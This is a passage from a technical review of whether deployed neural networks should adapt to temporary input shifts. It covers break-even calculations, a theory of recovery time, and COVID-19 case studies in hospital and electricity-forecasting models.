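| Lasting damage | Not found in adults | Not found | Shown | Not found |

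A single running average keeps no record of B, so it cannot show savings or spontaneous recovery. With a fixed rate, it also cannot get faster at switching. Two averages with different rates could produce both savings and spontaneous recovery, as in Smith and colleagues' model.

Faster switching is the hardest effect to compare. In the red-glasses study, people came to start out better adapted, but they did not adapt at a faster rate. Some networks that update their weights become more accurate when the same corruption returns, but those tests did not measure how quickly the networks switched. For in-context adaptation, the evidence comes from models that Zeng and Wang trained further. The extra training changed the models' weights, so the improvement was not purely in-context.

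The human experiments on lasting damage mostly involved adults and ran for days at most. They do not show that brains are immune, since abnormal visual input during a critical period can cause lasting damage in young kittens.

### From similar behavior to similar mechanism

Even if people have aftereffects because their neurons become less responsive, a network with aftereffects may have them for a different reason. Concluding that the cause is the same requires three further claims, each of which could be false.

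Funke and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it scored 99.95%, compared with 88% for people. When the researchers changed the color or thickness of the lines, the network did little better than chance, while people scored 91% with white lines instead of black. The network had evidently learned something other than what makes an outline closed.

The cause of the effect in people also has to be clear. Suppression is a plausible cause of the usual tilt aftereffect, but it is still unclear whether the two-process model or context inference explains spontaneous recovery.

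Finally, inferring a shared mechanism from a shared effect requires that no other mechanism could produce that effect. This assumption fails most often. In the "rotating snakes" illusion, a still picture appears to move. Funke and colleagues describe a network that reproduced the illusion, although in people it depends on blinks or small eye movements, which the network did not have.

Aftereffects in people and networks can arise from different mechanisms. A neuron's suppression depends on its own firing, while a batch-normalization layer's correction depends on the average of its inputs. Both lag behind a change in input, but an experiment could distinguish them.

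Pausing the input would be one way to test for a difference, because a biological neuron recovers when nothing is on the screen, while a running average doesn't change until the next batch arrives.

Networks with batch normalization would also differ from people in how adaptation depends on location. Batch normalization subtracts the same amount at every position in a channel, so adapting to a pattern on the left should shift the signals from both sides equally, whereas suppression affects only the units that responded. Quiroga and colleagues measured the aftereffect by having people compare a pattern on the adapted side with one on the other side. An equal shift on both sides would have largely cancelled out in that comparison.

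The choice of test affects how well a result can distinguish suppression from a lagging average. Suppose an aftereffect of any kind is 95% likely if suppression is the cause and 90% likely if a lagging average is. Observing one then multiplies the odds in favor of suppression by only 1.06. If an aftereffect confined to one side is 90% likely under suppression and 5% likely under a lagging average, observing it multiplies the odds by 18.

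## Whether to adapt to a shift that will end

Engineers can choose whether a deployed network adapts to a shift, whereas a person wearing prism glasses adapts whether or not it is useful. If engineers expect A to return, they can hold the network fixed and accept its errors during B, or let it adapt and accept some errors after A returns.

### The case for each choice

The case for holding the network fixed has four premises:

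1. B will end soon.
2. The network's errors during B are tolerable.
3. Adapting would cause errors on A after the return, whereas a frozen network recovers exactly.
4. Engineers tested the original network before deployment, and nobody has tested the adapted one.

Maharana and colleagues describe forgetting in a deployed network as losing an ability to generalize that its developers had already checked. But they note that a frozen network cannot recover from a shift that its training did not prepare it for. If B turns out to be permanent, the network will keep making errors.

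The case for adapting has three premises:

1. The network's errors during B are costly.
2. Adapting can reduce them substantially before B ends.
3. The reduction outweighs the aftereffect and the risk of collapse.

A good chance that B will recur strengthens this case, because the network may relearn B faster the next time.

A single inequality combines these considerations. Suppose B lasts n batches and the frozen network's error is higher by h on each. Adapting is better if

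nh > E_B + E_A + pC − rS

where E_B is the total extra error during B while the network adapts, E_A is the total aftereffect, p is the chance of collapse, C is the cost of a collapse, r is the chance that B recurs, and S is the error that earlier learning would then save.

In the invented run from the first section, fog raises the error from 5% to 30%, and adapting lowers it in a straight line to 15% over 200 batches. If the fog lasts exactly that long, the frozen network accumulates 25 × 200 = 5,000 point-batches of extra error, where a point-batch is one percentage point on one batch. The adapting network accumulates 3,500 during the fog and 280 after it, which is 1,220 fewer in total. A collapse that pushed the error to 90% for 100 batches before anyone noticed would add 8,500. Adapting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of such a collapse is below about 14%. If there is an even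 chance that the fog returns and the network relearns it four times as fast, the limit rises to about 21%.

Holding tends to be better than adapting when a shift is short, because most of the benefit of adapting comes late. If the fog lifted after 50 batches, adapting would have saved only 94 point-batches. An aftereffect that started at 2.3 points and faded over 80 batches would cancel that saving.

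### A break-even calculation

For a running average, we can calculate the tradeoff exactly. Suppose a channel's mean shifts by d for n batches and then returns, and we measure the error on each batch as the squared difference between the channel's mean and the mean that the layer subtracts. A layer with fixed statistics has an error of d² on each shifted batch and zero afterwards, so its total error is nd².

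Now suppose the layer keeps a running mean, updates it at a rate of 0.1, and normalizes each batch before updating. Its error during B starts at d and shrinks by a tenth per batch, so its squared error shrinks by a factor of 0.81. The cost during B is

d²(1 − 0.9²ⁿ) / 0.19

When A returns, the error starts at d(1 − 0.9ⁿ) and shrinks in the same way, which adds

d²(1 − 0.9ⁿ)² / 0.19

The two costs add up to 2d²(1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.19. The table gives them in units of d².

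| Length of B (batches) | Holding | Adapting: during B | Adapting: after the return | Adapting: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.81 | 0.19 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.43 | 0.88 | 4.31 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.62 | 2.23 | 6.86 |
| 20 | 20 | 5.19 | 4.06 | 9.25 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.26 | 5.21 | 10.47 |

Holding is slightly better for a shift of one batch, the two choices tie at two batches, and adapting is better for anything longer. The tie occurs at two batches for any update rate because adapting reduces the loss on the second batch of B by as much as it adds after the return. For longer shifts, the total loss from adapting depends on the rate. Over a ten-batch shift and the return, it is 9.6 at a rate of 0.01 and 2.7 at a rate of 0.5.

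The break-even point comes this early because the error is squared. Adapting replaces a few large errors with many small ones, and squaring gives large errors more weight. If we instead add up the absolute errors, a ten-batch shift produces a total of 10d with fixed statistics and 13d with the running mean, and adapting reduces the total only for shifts of 17 batches or more. Adapting would therefore suit a classifier that tolerates small offsets but fails on large ones. For a classifier that loses accuracy steadily as the offset grows, it would be better to keep the statistics fixed through longer shifts.

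Errors on A may also matter more than errors on B, for example if a person supervises the system during unusual conditions but not during normal ones. For the ten-batch shift with squared error, holding becomes the better choice if an error on A counts more than 2.4 times as much as one on B.

### The standing cost of noise

These figures leave out sampling noise. A running mean that never stops updating is always slightly wrong, even when nothing has shifted. If a single batch's mean has variance v, a running mean with a rate of 0.1 has variance v/19, and this noise affects the layer on every batch of both A and B.

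For a ten-batch shift, adapting reduces total squared error by 3.14d² before noise is counted. Suppose the shift is half a standard deviation and each batch supplies 64 independent values. Then v is d²/16, and noise adds that much error in about 956 batches, so adapting is worthwhile only if such shifts come more often than that. With four independent values per batch, the limit falls to about 60 batches. A slower average has less noise but also reduces the error from the shift by less, so the limits change only modestly. At a rate of 0.01, for example, the limit of 60 batches becomes 78.

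An obvious way to avoid this cost is to update only after detecting a change, but detection takes time. Gafni and colleagues cite a result that detecting a change of size Δ in a signal with noise σ takes on the order of

(σ²/Δ²) log(1/δ)

observations, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. In the example with four values per batch, the shift is as large as the noise in a batch mean. At a failure rate of 1%, the formula gives about five batches, which is half the length of the shift. With 64 values per batch, one batch would usually be enough.

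Storing data from B can make adapting more worthwhile if B recurs. Gafni and colleagues tested this with recorded readings from an electronic nose (a set of gas sensors) at three concentrations of the chemical diacetyl. They arranged the readings into 63 periods in random order and did not give the algorithms the concentration. Their method, which reuses compatible data from earlier periods, had a lower total error than three alternatives: a running average, a method that restarted after each detected change, and a library of stored models. The task was to track a single mean, which is simpler than anything a neural network would normally do.

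### Recovery complexity

Updating weights without labels is harder to analyze than updating a mean, because the updates may move the weights in the wrong direction. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of how long such adaptation must take. It defines recovery complexity, τ(ε, δ), as the earliest step after a shift from which the probability that the excess loss exceeds ε is at most δ at every step. If τ(0.1, 0.05) is 200, then at each step from the 200th onward, the excess loss has at least a 95% chance of being no more than 0.1.

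"Excess" here means the network's loss minus the loss it would have at the nearby weights that best satisfy the label-free objective. A network with a perfect score has therefore done only as well as that objective allows.

The theory assumes that the label-free objective points roughly the right way. If ψ is the label-free loss and ℓ is the true loss, their gradients must satisfy

∇ψ · ∇ℓ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

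where α is positive and ζ is zero or more. When the true gradient is large, the first term on the right dominates, so a small step that lowers ψ also lowers ℓ. When the true gradient is small, ζ may outweigh that term, and the step may raise ℓ instead. This sets a limit on accuracy that more time cannot remove.

Under this and other conditions, Zhou and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on recovery time that match up to constants and a logarithmic factor. When ζ is small enough, the recovery time is roughly proportional to

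K / (Nα²ε)

where N is the batch size and K is at least 1 and grows as successive inputs become more alike. Halving the acceptable excess loss doubles the recovery time, and halving α quadruples it.

The learning rate creates a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A high rate brings the weights close to the new solution quickly, but gradient noise then keeps them moving around it. A lower rate reduces this movement but takes longer to bring the weights close. The running mean's update rate creates the same trade-off.

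Zhou and colleagues checked the formula on a problem with one adjustable number, θ, whose best value jumps from 0 to 3. The table gives the average recovery time over 100 runs.

| α, with batches of 16 | Steps to recover | Batch size, with α = 0.2 | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 322 | 1 | 323.5 |
| 0.10 | 77 | 4 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 64 | 6 |

They also used labels to measure α for TENT on real images, and its sign matched whether TENT helped. On ImageNet-C, α was 0.171 and TENT raised accuracy by an average of 14.66 points. When consecutive images were strongly correlated, α fell to −0.028, and TENT lowered accuracy by 12.65 points and helped with none of the 15 corruptions.

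The size of α is less informative across datasets. TENT's largest gain, 22.96 points, came on CIFAR-10-C, where α was 0.066. On CIFAR-100-C, α was 0.705 and the gain was 14.13 points. Engineers cannot measure α during deployment without labels, so they cannot use it directly to decide whether to adapt.

### What the theory leaves out when A returns early

The definition of recovery complexity assumes that B lasts forever. If A returns before the network has recovered, it fails the test throughout B, however much adapting reduced its loss.

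The one-number problem shows how misleading recovery time can be. The loss is half the squared distance from the best value, so it jumps to 4.5 at the shift, and the network has recovered when the loss falls below 1. In this example, there is no noise and recovery takes 77 steps. If A returns after 40 steps, the loss on B has fallen only to 2.1, and the loss on A starts at 0.5. The network has not recovered, so adapting achieved nothing by that measure. But the network's total loss, including the aftereffect, is about 150, compared with 180 for a network that stayed at 0.

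The upper bound also assumes that the network was already within ε of the best achievable loss on the distribution it has just left. If the inputs return to A early, the network never got that close on B, so the published bound does not cover this case. This may not matter, because the bound depends only logarithmically on the starting loss, and a network that has barely moved away from A has little distance to cover.

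For a long stream, Zhou and colleagues bound the share of steps on which the excess loss is too high by

δ + (number of periods × τ) / (number of steps)

This formula treats the return to A like a first encounter with a new condition, even though a frozen network that began within the target on A would meet that target again as soon as A returned. The formula also applies to abrupt shifts only when the target is loose, because ε must exceed a quantity that grows with the largest single-step change. The theory's bounds imply that a network that was optimal on A would stay within that loose target throughout B without adapting.

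The theory also excludes collapse by assuming that the weights stay in a region around their original values where the loss is well behaved. It can therefore help estimate how long B must last before adapting can reach a given accuracy, but not whether adapting is better than holding.

### How much a better frozen network helps

Better training reduces a frozen network's errors during B, leaving fewer for adaptation to correct. On the easy CCC stream, Lim and colleagues' frozen vision transformer was 3.5 points more accurate than the best of the adapted convolutional networks described earlier, but on the hard stream it was 7.4 points less accurate. Choosing a better network therefore helped more than adapting a weaker one when corruption was mild, but not when it was severe.

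Adapting the transformer itself was risky, because CMF helped on the easy stream but caused a collapse on the hard one. If the two streams were equally likely, adapting would lose about 3 points on average.

Training on large collections of images and text also reduces the harm from corruption, but doesn't eliminate it. In Kang and Guo's tests on CIFAR-10-C, TENT improved MetaCLIP by 8.6 points, although standard CLIP gained almost nothing on average. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network with TENT was about three points more accurate than MetaCLIP without adaptation. This comparison is uneven because only the ordinary network had trained specifically on clean CIFAR-10 images.

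These results come from models of modest size, so they are weak evidence about the largest current systems.

If engineers can foresee the shifted inputs and obtain labels for them, they can include them in the original training. In Panagiotakopoulos and colleagues' rain experiments, training on rain from the start beat self-adaptation by 17 points in the heaviest rain and by 11 points in clear weather afterwards. Adaptation is most useful for conditions that engineers did not foresee or had no labels for.

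### The COVID-19 pandemic as a test

The pandemic changed the inputs of many deployed models within weeks, and some of the changes later reversed. The table compares four studies of what happened.

| System | Type of model | Updated with pandemic data | Tested after conditions eased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals | Not stated | Not reported | No |
| Electricity demand in Melbourne | Neural networks and simpler methods | Some versions | Yes |
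| Deaths after surgery in Munich | Neural networks and decision trees | Some versions | Yes |
| Deaths in Toronto hospitals | Recurrent neural network | Some versions | Only until August 2020 |

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had 35% fewer patients, which would have raised the share to 14% even with the same number of alerts, but the number of alerts also rose by 43%.

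The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them. Pausing a model is an alternative to holding it fixed or adapting it, and it makes sense when staff can do the work without the model. The study did not measure accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct. Its data also end that April, before any return to normal.

### Electricity demand during and after lockdown

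Prabowo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19*, studied 13 groups of buildings in Melbourne through two lockdowns and the periods after them. They trained each model on three months of data, then froze one version and gave another a training step after every hourly reading. The models included LSTM, a standard recurrent network, and FSNet, a network designed to adapt quickly without forgetting earlier patterns.

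The frozen models did badly during the lockdowns. With continued training, forecasting was easier during the lockdowns than before them. FSNet did better than ordinary continued training, particularly during unusual periods.

This supports adapting, though the frozen models were a weak baseline. At most sites, their training data were roughly a year old or more when the first lockdown began, so some of their errors probably came from slower changes. Electricity forecasting also suits adaptation unusually well because the correct answer arrives soon after each forecast, so the networks trained on real labels and avoided the main risk of label-free adaptation.

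Demand only partly returned to its pre-lockdown pattern, since it stayed different in at least one group of buildings after the first lockdown. A companion paper, *Continually learning out-of-distribution spatiotemporal data for robust energy forecasting* (2023), reports that continual learning improved forecasts both before and after lockdown. This gives no sign that lockdown data did more harm than good, but the comparisons were with models that never updated. Isolating the effect of the lockdown data would require comparing two continually trained networks, one of which skipped the lockdown months.

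### Predicting deaths after surgery

The closest real example of an A-B-A test comes from a hospital in Munich. In *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms*, Andonov, Ulm and colleagues (2023) predicted which surgical patients would die in hospital. During the first wave, in April and May 2020, emergencies rose from 18.0% to 22.8% of cases. From June to September, they fell back to 18.3%.

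The researchers trained two versions each of a neural network and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. One version used only data from before the pandemic, and the other also used data from the first wave. The table gives the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as higher-risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | First wave | After the first wave | Second wave | After the second wave |
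|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, pre-pandemic data | 0.914 | 0.907 | 0.958 | 0.899 |
| Neural network, first wave added | – | 0.747 | 0.912 | 0.884 |
| XGBoost, pre-pandemic data | 0.914 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| XGBoost, first wave added | – | 0.907 | 0.942 | 0.937 |

Both retrained models did worse than the originals in every later period, and the neural network did much worse just after the first wave. Andonov and colleagues conclude that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, because a change may be temporary.

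The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. First-wave patients made up only about 2% of the retraining data. The retrained network was also less accurate than the original when each was tested on held-out patients from its own training period, scoring 0.877 compared with 0.942. A third network, trained on data from the whole period up to October 2021, scored only 0.885. The researchers tuned each network separately, so the later ones may have been poorer fits.

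The low score of 0.747 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.608 to 0.887. For the same period, the retrained XGBoost model's reported sensitivity of 0.462 and its confidence interval are consistent with 6 correct predictions out of 13 deaths. But 61 patients died in that period, and the original model's figures are consistent with a test on all 61. The retrained models may have been tested on a smaller and different group of patients. If so, the comparison for the months just after the first wave, which matters most for an A-B-A stream, is unfair.

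### Preparing in advance and choosing when to update

A follow-up at the same hospital, *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* (Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues, 2024), examined whether different training could have prevented the drop. The researchers trained 22 neural networks on data from 2014 to 2019. The networks' average score on the measure used in the table fell from 0.90 in early 2020 to 0.84 in the first wave. Giving older data less weight, training only on the latest six months, and rescaling the inputs all failed to prevent a drop across the various types of model.

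These results rule out less than they seem to. For the first of these measures, the researchers multiplied the input values by a factor that grew with time, which distorts old records rather than reducing their influence on training. Every first-wave score also depended on the same 22 deaths, so testing many models added little independent evidence.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, simulated a network that updated itself at seven Toronto hospitals. The network predicted deaths within two weeks, and it retrained when a statistical test on its outputs detected a shift. The test needed no labels, but the retraining did. Updating after a detected shift worked better than updating on a fixed schedule or not at all, while longer periods of training caused forgetting. The direction of this result is more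 credible than the reported size of the benefit, which is implausible because a gain of 0.44 on the same measure would mean that the frozen network did little better than guessing at best.

The best version trained on the previous 60 days of data, partly because outcomes take time to reach the records. The first wave in Munich lasted about two months, so a network that waited for 60 days of first-wave data would have finished adapting to B just as A returned. It would have gained almost nothing from adapting and still had the aftereffect.

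Andonov and colleagues suggest running the old and updated models side by side and comparing their predictions with actual outcomes. This keeps the original available if the shift ends, but the comparison can be slow when the outcome is rare. The Munich hospital recorded about 15 deaths a month after the first wave, so a comparison there might take many months to distinguish two similar models, and conditions could change again in the meantime.
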